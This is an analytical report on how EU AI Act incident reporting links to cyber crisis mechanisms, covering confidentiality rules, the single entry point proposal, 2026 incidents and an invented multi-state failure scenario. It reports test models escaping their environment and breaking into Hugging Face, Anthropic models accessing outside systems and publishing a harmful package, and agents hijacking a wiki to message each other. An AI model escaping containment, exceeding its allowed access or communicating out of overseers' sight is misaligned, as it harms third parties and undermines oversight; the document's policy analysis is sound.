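This task probably does not cover AI Act reports. It begins only when a large-scale incident calls for action at Union level, whereas a report to the AI Office might be the first sign that such an incident is developing. Annex II also lists no AI Act mechanism. Elsewhere the Blueprint refers to sectoral mechanisms "such as those listed" in the annex, which suggests that the list is not exhaustive. But the AI Act's reporting rules exist to inform a supervisor, so they probably do not count as a crisis mechanism.

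ARGUS offers a way around the problem because it is listed in Annex II. If the AI Office entered a warning in ARGUS during a large-scale incident, the Commission's linking task would cover that warning. This is a roundabout way for two parts of the Commission to communicate, but it would give a cautious official a written basis for sharing the information.

### Whether an internal link is enough

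There is a good case that the Commission needs no formal rule to share this information, since its officials can call a colleague without a legal basis. The AI Office is part of the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, which also handles cybersecurity policy, and the same commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, oversees both areas. The Cyber Blueprint already treats the Commission as the channel through which other EU bodies work with EU-CyCLONe, so a separate seat for the AI Office might add little.

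It also helps if only 5 to 15 providers have to report, because a few officials can get to know them and judge each case. Requiring the Office to forward every report could be worse than having no rule, because EU-CyCLONe's members would receive many compliance files of no use to them and might overlook an important one.

The weakness of this arrangement is that it depends heavily on individuals. Suppose a provider reports on a Friday that an update is producing wrong forecasts for customers in the energy sector. An official at the AI Office has to recognise that the compliance report is also a warning, find out who represents the Commission in EU-CyCLONe and reach that person before the weekend. The representative then has to persuade the network to consider the problem, though its members may doubt that a wrong forecast is a cybersecurity incident. None of these steps has a deadline, so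 an official could wait until Monday without breaking any rule.

The Office may also have reasons not to share information. It could be preparing a case against the same provider and want to protect the evidence, or worry that the company will be less candid in future. A written duty to share would protect an official who raised the alarm early and turned out to be wrong.

Proximity is also a weaker argument for the ERCC, which belongs to DG ECHO, the civil protection department, under a different commissioner. Its staff are on duty at all hours, but they would need someone to explain how a fault in a language model might lead to a request for generators.

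The internal link would probably work in a long, visible incident, such as a week of attacks on hospitals, because the crisis bodies would think to ask the AI Office for information. It would be much less reliable when the provider's report is the first sign of trouble.

The Commission could fix much of this with a short internal instruction. Jacob Krell, whom Muncaster quotes on cyber warnings in general, wants Europe to have "shared rules for confidence, urgency, and action". For the AI Office, such rules could specify how sure it must be before it calls, whom it should call, how many hours it has to do so, and what it should recommend.

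The Cyber Blueprint allows for such improvements. EU-CyCLONe should update its diagrams of information flows when necessary, and the Council may adopt guidelines to close "missing links" that exercises reveal. To reveal a missing link with the AI Office, an exercise would first have to involve the Office. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* mentions ransomware and leaked passenger data in the June exercise but no failing AI model, so the participants had no obvious reason to call the Office.

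### Inside the member states

The same problem exists within member states, where up to four bodies may be involved: the market surveillance authority, the CSIRT, the cyber crisis authority and the general crisis or civil protection centre. Only the first receives reports under the AI Act, while the others are linked to EU-CyCLONe, the IPCR and the ERCC.

EU law does little to connect AI regulators with crisis bodies. Article 13 of NIS2 requires governments to ensure, "to the extent possible", that their cyber authorities cooperate with other listed regulators, including those responsible for other "sector-specific" EU laws. The AI Act applies across sectors, so a government could argue that the list does not cover its AI regulators, although nothing prevents it from including them.

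The Cyber Blueprint is a little more helpful, since it recognises that a "sectoral" authority may be the first to learn of a significant incident and encourages member states to share the information in the networks. But once the IPCR is active, the Blueprint asks national crisis authorities to collect information from the cyber crisis authorities and the national sectoral crisis mechanisms. An AI regulator is normally neither, so its information could be left out unless someone asked for it.

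Italy and Ireland have organised these functions very differently.

| | Italy | Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Main AI market surveillance authority | National Cybersecurity Agency | 15 existing bodies, each for its own field |
| Home of the national CSIRT | National Cybersecurity Agency | National Cyber Security Centre |
| Steps from an AI report to the CSIRT | One, inside the agency | Two: find the right regulator, which then contacts the Centre |

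Italy's agency also coordinates cyber crisis management, with the defence ministry responsible for its own area. A report of a failing model could therefore reach the country's representatives in EU-CyCLONe without leaving the agency. However, Italy's financial supervisors remain responsible for AI in banking and insurance, and a request for generators would come from a separate body, the Civil Protection Department.

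Ireland's model has a different strength, because a regulator that already supervises medical devices or banks should understand the consequences of a failure better than a cybersecurity agency would. But the regulator has to recognise that a product failure might be the start of a crisis and then contact the National Cyber Security Centre. Some of the 15 bodies may never have done so before.

Ireland's arrangements matter to other countries because many American technology companies have their European base there. Article 75(1a) requires the AI Office to inform only the provider's home regulator. If one of these companies' systems failed in another country, the news could therefore pass from Brussels to an Irish regulator, then to Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, and then through EU-CyCLONe before it reached the countries affected. It would be simpler for the Commission to call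 those countries directly.

### Confidentiality under Article 78

Officials who want to share a report also have to consider Article 78 of the AI Act. It obliges the Commission, market surveillance authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. The protected interests include:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
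- inspections, investigations and audits;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

Article 55 applies the same rules to the reports that providers of general-purpose models send to the AI Office.

The article is less of a barrier than this list suggests. Its fourth paragraph preserves the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. A lawyer could object that it only preserves rights that exist elsewhere, and that no law gives the AI Office a duty to inform EU-CyCLONe. However, NIS2 gives the Commission a place in EU-CyCLONe, which exists partly to exchange information, so the Commission has a reasonable basis for sharing a warning there.

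Separating a warning from the full report also helps. A report may describe how the model works, which safeguards failed and what users typed into it. A warning to electricity companies needs only the product's name and version, the symptoms, when they began and a recommended action. A warning such as "Since six this morning this version has been underestimating demand; go back to the previous one" reveals no trade secret, though it could embarrass the provider.

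The quickest solution may be to ask the provider for permission to share information. The Code of Practice does not require the first report to include a summary for other authorities. If the AI Office asked for a one-paragraph summary that it could share immediately, the provider's lawyers could clear it before the provider sent the report, and officials would not have to edit a confidential document during an emergency. If the provider refused, the Office would have to rely on its own reading of Article 78.

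Two rules are more restrictive. Article 75a(8) limits how the Office can use information from its investigations of AI systems. Article 78 protects certain exchanges about high-risk systems that police, border or asylum authorities use. If disclosing this information would endanger public or national security, the recipient must first consult the national regulator that supplied it and the authority using the system. A failure in an AI system for border checks could therefore be harder to discuss than one in a commercial product.

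### Classified information and secure channels

Trade secrets mainly restrict what the AI Office can tell the crisis bodies, while classification is more likely to restrict what those bodies can tell the Office. For example, if an intelligence service had traced an attack on a model's provider to a foreign government, the Office might be unable to learn why the cyber networks were so worried.

For sensitive information that is not classified, the Council of the European Union suggests considering informal tools such as the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that cybersecurity teams use to show how far a message may be shared. Red restricts it to the individual recipients, while amber lets them share it within their organisation and with clients who need to know. Amber would suit many AI warnings, because a CSIRT could pass them to the hospitals or power companies at risk. However,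 the label is a convention and does not override Article 78.

Classified information is subject to binding rules and must be handled on approved systems. The Cyber Blueprint says EU-CyCLONe and the CSIRTs network should be able to use the EU institutions' secure channels for documents marked "EU Restricted", the lowest of the EU's four classification levels. It makes no similar provision for AI regulators. The AI Office could presumably use the Commission's own systems, but a product regulator in a member state may have no approved system.

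The institutions and networks also lack a common set of tools for everyday sensitive communication. They have until the end of 2027 to agree on one. It should cover voice, video, messaging and document sharing, and use open protocols and software managed by an EU-based organisation. Even if everyone meets the deadline, officials will have to install the tools and learn to use them.

National AI regulators are not parties to this agreement, so they could still be sending incident reports by ordinary email after the crisis networks have moved to safer tools. Including them from the start would be easier than connecting them later, especially because the duty to report on high-risk systems takes effect in the same month as the deadline for the tools.

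### The proposed single entry point

A company hit by one incident may have to report it under several laws, to different authorities and on different forms. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for these reports. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the idea as "report once, share many". The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a separate bill from the Omnibus that amended the AI Act.

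Under the original proposal, ENISA would develop and run the entry point, building on the reporting platform for the Cyber Resilience Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists six laws that the entry point would cover, and the AI Act is not one of them. The six are NIS2, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), DORA, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, the eIDAS regulation on electronic identification and the Cyber Resilience Act.

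The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) asked for an entry point that would also cover the AI Act, with a single reporting template and more consistent deadlines.

Adding the AI Act to the platform would not by itself send AI reports to crisis bodies, because the platform would send each report to the recipients named in the relevant law. AI Act reports would still go to the AI Office and the market surveillance authorities. The addition would help when one event fell under two laws. If thieves stole a model's weights from a company that also had to report under NIS2, a single form could reach both a CSIRT and the AI Office at once. Because NIS2 sets a 24-hour deadline, the Office could learn of the theft four days before the Code requires a report.

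Some governments objected to the central platform. In March 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden circulated a joint *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* in the Council. According to Agence Europe, the states that rejected the proposal thought the system would be complex and could put information systems and national security at risk. The security concern is serious because a platform holding reports from across the Union would be an attractive target for attackers.

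The Council was due to agree its position at the end of June, but a group of member states led by Germany asked for more time, according to the Czech association AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Council agreed its position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position would replace the central entry point with one in each member state, and add an information point at EU level and rules to make cross-border notification more consistent. Negotiations will start once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The entry point is therefore still a proposal, and its final form is undecided.

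National entry points would suit NIS2 better than the AI Act. Under NIS2, a power company's report would go straight to the government that has to deal with the power cut. But under the AI Act, a Californian provider of a general-purpose model reports to one office in Brussels, and it would seem to gain little from choosing among 27 national portals. If the negotiators did add the AI Act, they would need a separate arrangement for these providers.

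### What the July 2026 action plan adds

The European Commission's action plan on cybersecurity and AI could have connected the two systems, but none of its nine key actions would send AI Act incident reports to a crisis body. The actions range from guidance on AI-powered threats to training for cybersecurity staff. The plan does not mention EU-CyCLONe, the IPCR or the Cyber Blueprint. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the plan as mostly recommendations.

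For incident response, the Commission relies mainly on existing cybersecurity tools, which it wants governments to use "to their full extent". It also encourages them to convert services from the Cybersecurity Reserve into preventive work, such as scanning for vulnerabilities and testing defences. This could prevent some incidents, but it would not help anyone learn of one sooner.

Three other parts of the plan come closer to creating a route for warnings:

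- The Commission calls for "structured information sharing" on AI-driven threats through the Union's networks, and ENISA should explore ways to help AI providers share what they know about attackers.
- The planned European centre for evaluating AI models would produce early warnings, but the plan does not specify who would receive them.
- Member states should assess the preparedness of critical infrastructure together in the NIS Cooperation Group, a forum for cybersecurity policy, working with the AI Board "as appropriate".

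ENISA's work with providers looks like the most promising route. As secretariat of both cyber networks, the agency could pass a company's warning to the CSIRTs without waiting for the AI Office to process a compliance file. But the arrangement would be voluntary, and the plan sets no date for it. It is also about attacks, so a provider that had released a faulty update with no attacker involved would have no obvious reason to send ENISA threat intelligence.

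The plan understandably emphasises attacks, since it is about cybersecurity. A more capable group of European evaluators should help the AI Office judge reports. The Commission has promised to review progress regularly and adapt the actions where necessary. It could use a review to specify who should receive the evaluation centre's warnings and to give the AI Office a contact in EU-CyCLONe. Neither step would require a change in the law.

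## What happened in the incidents of 2026

Two incidents in 2026 involved parts of these arrangements. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. That case fell mainly to the AI Office. In October, the European Commission detected what it called an AI-generated cyber campaign against itself, which came under separate cybersecurity rules for the EU's own institutions.

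### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models left the test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure while looking for the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI (2026) called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

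Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model at the time. The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and TechTimes' *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* (2026), which covers Anthropic and the Commission.

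| Date | Who told whom |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public that an AI agent has attacked it |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own models with the attack |
| By 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the Commission |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts checking its own past tests |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells three organisations that its models accessed their systems |
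| By 31 July | Anthropic tells the Commission, then the public |
| 31 July | A Commission official tells reporters that both companies informed it before they published |

If the official was right, OpenAI told the Commission within about two days of the first alert, and perhaps within hours of tracing the attack to its own models. The Code of Practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It is not public whether the company sent a report with all the items listed in the Code or simply called the AI Office.

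By then the AI Office had no attack left to contain, because Hugging Face's security team had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before OpenAI got in touch. The Office could still question the company and learn from the case.

Some politicians felt they had heard too late. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, told The Next Web, "we learned of it from a corporate blog". This doesn't necessarily contradict the Commission, because Article 55 does not require it to pass incident reports to Parliament.

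In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal OpenAI team saw models under test reaching the internet without permission. The Next Web reports that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. On their own, these events would probably have counted as near misses, which have no reporting deadline. A duty to report near misses might have brought the AI Office and OpenAI into contact in June, but only if the company had recognised the problem. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the earlier activity was.

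### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. In six of those runs, across three incidents, Anthropic found that its models had accessed the live systems of outside organisations. The earliest dated from April. In one incident, a model published a harmful software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the site removed it.

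The April incident therefore went unreported for about three months. This did not breach the Code's deadlines, which start only when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. But an affected organisation had no warning from Anthropic until late July, when the review found the incident.

It is hard to check whether Anthropic met the five-day deadline. If it became aware of the incidents between 23 and 27 July, its report was due between 28 July and 1 August. Anthropic told the Commission before publishing on 31 July, but the exact day it did so is not public.

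TechTimes does not report which countries the 15 systems were in. A national CSIRT would need to find this out first, because any of the systems could have belonged to an organisation it was responsible for. Their location would matter much less to a regulator investigating Anthropic's test procedures.

### Did OpenAI have to report the breach?

Experts disagree about whether the AI Act required a report of the July breach. In an October article, Bastians and Herbosch argue that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the think tank cep in August, that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules.

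Küsters relies mainly on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI was conducting an internal test, and it had not released the model that did most of the work. He also points out that the duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market.

The second point is weaker than the first. OpenAI was already such a provider because of its released models, and Article 55 requires providers to report "relevant information about serious incidents" without expressly limiting this to incidents caused by a released model. A narrower reading is still possible because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release.

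There are three ways around the exemption for testing:

- **Real-world testing.** Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the models certainly affected real systems. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so an escape from a closed test does not fit it well.
- **Activity that is no longer testing.** An attack on another company is hard to describe as research or development, even if it began as a test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute makes a similar argument in MLex (2026), saying the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.
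- **The released model.** The exemption covers activity before a model reaches the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in the EU, its part in the breach would fall outside the exemption.

The argument about GPT-5.6 Sol is the strongest because it depends on a fact about the model, not on a generous reading of the law. OpenAI has confirmed that Sol agents copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data. The argument would fail if only unreleased models had taken part, which could easily happen in future incidents because companies tend to test their most capable models before release.

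The European Commission has suggested a fourth possibility, telling MLex that internal use of a model, including this kind of testing, might count as placing it on the market. It said it would assess each incident separately. Recital 97 of the Act gives this some support, because it excludes models used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential for a product or service and do not affect people's rights. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said the Commission's answer was "not enough for legal certainty".

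Even if the Act covers the models, the breach has to be a serious incident. Nobody died, and there is no sign that critical infrastructure failed. Hugging Face had to repair its systems, but it could still use its property. The models obtained what OpenAI called "limited private data", and if that data was personal, this might have breached data protection law. Even then, the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems would treat the breach as a serious incident only if it interfered with people's rights on a large scale.

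The Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines both explicitly cover serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it had good reason to treat the breach as reportable, although a court applying only the Act's definition might disagree.

American law was no clearer. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Three of the four categories of incident in these laws require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach met every part of that test. They also argue that many incidents of this kind do not need an urgent report. A short notice followed by a fuller account could be enough, so that engineers can stop the damage first.

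Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with non-EU countries with which they have suitable confidentiality agreements. This could be useful in an incident involving an American developer, since American authorities might otherwise know less about the incident than the AI Office does.

### A report that may not have been necessary

In September, another OpenAI case led to an incident report that the Commission has publicly confirmed. OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages, writing about 18,000 posts in two months. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September.

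Two days later, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI had submitted an incident report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. He would not say when it arrived. Reuters had reported that the company's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before they confirmed it publicly. Without the report's submission date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI acted "without undue delay".

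*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the wiki case does not obviously meet the Act's definition. This seems right, because there is no evidence of injury, damaged infrastructure or serious harm to property. The argument does not carry over to the Hugging Face case, where the models broke into a company's systems and took private data.

Hennis suggests that the Code made it easier for OpenAI to report a borderline case, since signatories agree that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. He also notes that three of the Code's risk assessment measures mention near misses. Providers are expected to learn from near misses internally even when they do not have to report them.

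The wiki case also shows how difficult it can be to decide which national authority to inform. MLex calls the site German, while *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) places it in Graz, Austria. Austria had designated neither of its AI authorities by June, so OpenAI might have struggled to find someone to notify there.

### How the Commission responded

On 31 July the Commission could talk to OpenAI and Anthropic, but it could not compel them to answer because its powers over general-purpose models did not take effect until two days later. The official who spoke to reporters on 31 July did not rule out more formal steps.

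The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August to more than 30 providers around the world. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler. Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission had not confirmed whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

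The Commission made its sharpest public statement on 11 September, when Regnier said providers needed to "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

The warning had limited relevance to the July breach because the main model had never been on the market and so could not be recalled. OpenAI had already deactivated and encrypted that model and restricted researchers' access to it. A recall would make more sense for a released model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would take the model away from customers who had nothing to do with the test.

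Article 93 suggests that the AI Office can restrict models from the European market, although only through requests to providers, who face fines if they refuse. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the office has no such power. His point about enforcement is stronger, since a restricted model may remain available on the internet.

On 9 October, eleven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the European Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel. It lists the topics as loss of control of models, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI systems that improve themselves. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, described the information requests in her opening remarks. The requests covered, among other topics, whether providers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin,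 2026).

By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents. The Office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, Constantin writes, citing Euronews. Voluntary cooperation had therefore given the Office an early warning but not all the evidence it wanted.

In November the Commission asked for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Meanwhile, a group of civil society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers called on the Commission to follow its requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines.

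*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission takes that approach, it may never have to decide whether the July breach was a reportable serious incident.

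Four or five months is not unusual for building a legal case against a large company, but it would be extremely slow for managing an incident. In November, four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission was still asking which parts of the EU had been affected. It may already have had partial answers, but officials dealing with a spreading attack would need a list of affected countries on the first day.

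### Were the crisis bodies involved?

Neither OpenAI's disclosure nor the Commission's reported remarks mention a national CSIRT, EU-CyCLONe or the IPCR. As of October 2026, the Council's list of IPCR activations does not include one for the breach. The cyber networks may still have discussed the breach, because CSIRTs can exchange information without announcing it.

ENISA is the closest known link to the two cyber networks. The Commission told MLex that it was working with the agency on the incidents. According to Cornelißen, by 10 September ENISA also had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. ENISA could have passed on what it learned to the networks, but it is not publicly known whether it did.

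The breach probably did not qualify as a large-scale incident, since there is no evidence of a significant impact in two member states. It could have become one, because many European companies download models from Hugging Face, and an intruder who secretly altered a popular model might have reached thousands of them. OpenAI has not reported any such tampering. The Cyber Blueprint encourages early warnings to the CSIRTs network about potential large-scale incidents, and the possibility of tampering would have justified one.

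Hugging Face may also have had to report the attack to a CSIRT or another cybersecurity authority if NIS2 covers its services in the EU, for example as cloud computing. The 24-hour deadline for an early warning would then have expired well before OpenAI discovered the source of the attack, so Hugging Face could have described an AI agent in the warning but could not have said whose it was.

The companies' public posts were probably the most useful warning for everyone else. Any CSIRT could read Hugging Face's post on 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed its role. OpenAI also promised to notify the owners of other services whose accounts its models had used. A company that reported only to the AI Office would have left these people dependent on the Office to tell them.

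### The attack on the Commission

The Commission detected a cyber campaign against its own systems on 22 October 2026. It took several applications offline as a precaution and later restored most of them. On 19 November, Regnier confirmed the campaign and called it "AI-generated", according to *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026). The attackers were unknown and the investigation was continuing. *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the Commission had found no evidence of a data breach.

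EU institutions report attacks under their own law, Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2023/2841, rather than through the national reporting system under NIS2. The deadlines are the same as in NIS2 (24 hours, 72 hours and one month), but an institution reports a significant incident to CERT-EU. It must also inform the relevant authorities in the country where it is located.

CERT-EU helps the institution investigate and recover, and coordinates the response if several institutions are affected. It can share the technical traces of an attack with national teams through the CSIRTs network and request help for an institution from the Cybersecurity Reserve.

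The Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board supervises CERT-EU and checks whether the EU institutions follow the rules. Its members come from the institutions and agencies themselves. The Board is also responsible for a plan for major incidents, meaning those that exceed the capacity of an institution and CERT-EU to respond or that significantly affect at least two EU institutions, bodies or agencies. In a major incident, the Commission's representative on the Board is the contact point for EU-CyCLONe.

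If the October campaign counted as significant, the early warning was due on Friday 23 October, the fuller notification on Sunday 25 October, and the final report around 25 November, six days after the public confirmation. In the remarks Cameron quotes, Regnier did not say whether the Commission had classified the campaign as significant or what part CERT-EU had played. He also did not mention the Board, EU-CyCLONe or the IPCR.

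The public waited four weeks for confirmation. Such a delay can be justified, for example to avoid alerting attackers that they have been detected. It would be a problem for coordination only if other institutions and governments had also been waiting. The regulation is meant to prevent that, but there is no public information on whether it did so in October.

This route has a practical advantage over the AI Act because nobody has to establish what role AI played before asking for help. A technician can isolate a server without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the attack code. AI's involvement matters more later, when investigators want to find the attackers or stop them from using the same tool again.

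At that point the AI Office could help. If the attackers used a model that runs on its provider's servers, the provider might be able to find and block their accounts, but it may not know about the attack until the Commission tells it. If the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers, the provider would have no accounts to check. Regnier did not name a model in the remarks Cameron quotes.

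This information should have been unusually easy to pass on because the victim and the AI supervisor were parts of the same institution. A victim such as a hospital would not have that connection to the AI Office.

Many of the crisis channels run through the Commission, so governments could lose several at once if attackers disabled its systems during an emergency elsewhere. It is not public which applications the Commission took offline in October, but nothing suggests that they included its crisis systems.

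### What the two cases left untested

Neither incident caused an emergency across several member states. No government had to ask for generators or medical teams, and ministers did not have to agree on a response. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about the hardest parts of coordination, such as combining reports from different countries or deciding who gets help first.

The Hugging Face case tested whether a provider would tell the AI Office about a breach before the public found out. OpenAI and Anthropic both did, but both had signed the Code and intended to publish. A company that had not signed, or that hoped to keep an incident secret, might have behaved differently. OpenAI also probably did not need to reach the AI Office at a weekend, because it connected its models with the attack on a Monday and published on the Tuesday.

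The October campaign tested whether one large institution could protect its own systems. The Commission has its own technical staff and support from CERT-EU, and it could manage without several applications for a time. A hospital that switched off its applications might have to send patients elsewhere. If hospitals in three countries did so on the same day, their governments would need to know whether the attacks were connected. The EU's crisis bodies did not have to answer that question under pressure in either case.

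## A worked example of one model failing in four member states

The following emergency is invented. It applies the rules of December 2026 to a failure larger than any of that year's incidents.

At 08:00 on a Monday, an American company updates a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Three other firms have built products on the model, and within minutes all three products start to freeze. Hospitals in member states A and B use one of them to dispatch ambulances. A grid operator in C uses another to balance load, and the customs office in D uses the third to clear goods.

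The emergency then develops as follows:

- **Hour 6 (Monday, 14:00).** Officials learn that dispatch software failed in A and B at the same moment and suspect an attack.
- **Hour 20 (Tuesday, 04:00).** A patient in A dies after waiting too long for an ambulance.
- **Hour 24 (Tuesday, 08:00).** The software firms trace the fault to the update and tell the model's provider about it and about the death.
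- **Hour 26 (Tuesday, 10:00).** A's health ministry tells hospitals to stop using the dispatch software. B's hospitals keep using it.
- **Hour 30 (Tuesday, 14:00).** C needs generators because an overloaded transformer has burnt out.
- **Hour 52 (Wednesday, 12:00).** The provider restores the earlier version of the model.

In this example, NIS2 covers the hospitals, the grid operator and the customs office, and they notice the failure at once. The provider has signed the Code of Practice and takes all the time the Code allows for its first report. Assuming it takes that long is pessimistic, since OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face breach within about two days.

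### Who knows what, and when

| Time | Who must know by law | Who may know | Who can act, and with what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | No authority | The software firms | Hospitals can use telephones and paper, and the grid operator can switch to manual control |
| Hour 6 | Other affected states and ENISA, once a CSIRT knows that the incident crosses borders | Both cyber networks, the Council presidency | The networks can activate and share information; the presidency can activate the IPCR |
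| Hour 24 | CSIRTs or cyber authorities in all four states | The provider, the AI Office | The provider can restore the earlier version; governments can instruct their own hospitals under national law |
| Hour 48 | The ERCC and the countries that receive C's request | The AI Office | Other governments can send generators; the AI Office can request information; the Commission can order interim measures if it finds a prima facie infringement |
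| Hour 72 | The AI Office, but only if the damage in C is irreversible | National AI regulators | Ministers can agree on a joint response through the IPCR, which each government then carries out |
| Day 10 | Nobody new | The AI Office, national AI regulators | The AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board |
| Day 15 | The AI Office, since day 11 at the latest | Crisis bodies, if the Office shares the report | The Commission can open proceedings that may end in a fine |

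The hospitals and the grid operator must send their early warnings by about 08:00 on Tuesday. The provider first learns of its model's role at that hour, so its own reporting period starts then.

The deadline for the provider's report depends on whether the damage to the transformer in C counts as a "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure. If it does, the report is due at 08:00 on Thursday. The provider could argue that replacing one transformer is an ordinary repair. If that argument succeeds, the patient's death sets the deadline, and the report is due on Friday of the following week. By then, ten days would have passed since the hospitals sent their first warnings, and the model would have been working normally again for almost nine days.

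The AI Office could still call this an undue delay because the company has known the cause since Tuesday, but a signatory that met the Code's deadline would have a strong defence.

A second problem is that early warnings under NIS2 do not have to give the likely cause, which can wait for the final report. On Tuesday morning, the CSIRTs could be searching for an intruder while three software firms and an American company know that an update is the cause. The firms could tell them, and probably would if asked, but they have no deadline for doing so.

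### Counting the steps

The next table breaks the response into 21 steps. A step is "required" if binding law obliges someone to take it, and "discretionary" if someone has a recognised power or channel but can choose not to use it. It is "unprovided for" if no rule described in the earlier sections clearly covers it, although usually nothing forbids it.

| | Time | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
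| 1 | Hour 0 | The hospitals, the grid operator and the customs office tell their software firms | Unprovided for |
| 2 | Hour 6 | CSIRTs compare technical details in the CSIRTs network | Discretionary |
| 3 | Hour 6 | CSIRTs inform the other affected states and ENISA | Required |
| 4 | Hour 6 | EU-CyCLONe activates | Discretionary |
| 5 | Hour 6 | The cyber networks ask the AI Office whether a model could be the cause | Unprovided for |
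| 6 | Hour 24 | The hospitals, the grid operator and the customs office send early warnings | Required |
| 7 | Hour 24 | The software firms tell the model's provider | Discretionary |
| 8 | Hour 24 | The Council presidency activates the IPCR for information sharing | Discretionary |
| 9 | Hour 26 | A tells its hospitals to stop using the dispatch software | Discretionary |
| 10 | Hour 26 | An EU body settles the disagreement between A and B | Unprovided for |
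| 11 | Hour 30 | C asks for generators | Discretionary |
| 12 | Hour 30 | The ERCC forwards the request | Required |
| 13 | Hour 30 | Other governments offer generators | Discretionary |
| 14 | Hour 48 | The Commission and the diplomatic service write ISAA reports, if the IPCR is active | Required |
| 15 | Hour 48 | The AI Office asks the provider for information | Discretionary |
| 16 | Hour 48 | The AI Office shares what it knows through ARGUS or the Commission's representative in EU-CyCLONe | Discretionary |
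| 17 | Hour 48 | An EU body orders the provider to restore the earlier version | Unprovided for |
| 18 | Hour 72 | The hospitals, the grid operator and the customs office send fuller notifications | Required |
| 19 | Hour 72 or day 11 | The provider sends its first report to the AI Office | Required |
| 20 | Hour 72 or day 11 | The provider informs national AI regulators | Discretionary |
| 21 | Day 11 | The dispatch software firm reports the death to the AI regulator in A | Unprovided for |

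Six steps are required, ten are discretionary and five are unprovided for. Someone else might divide the response differently and get other totals.

A discretionary step can still be likely to happen. Governments often offer one another emergency aid, so C would probably get its generators. Step 7 is also likely, because the software firms want their products to work again.

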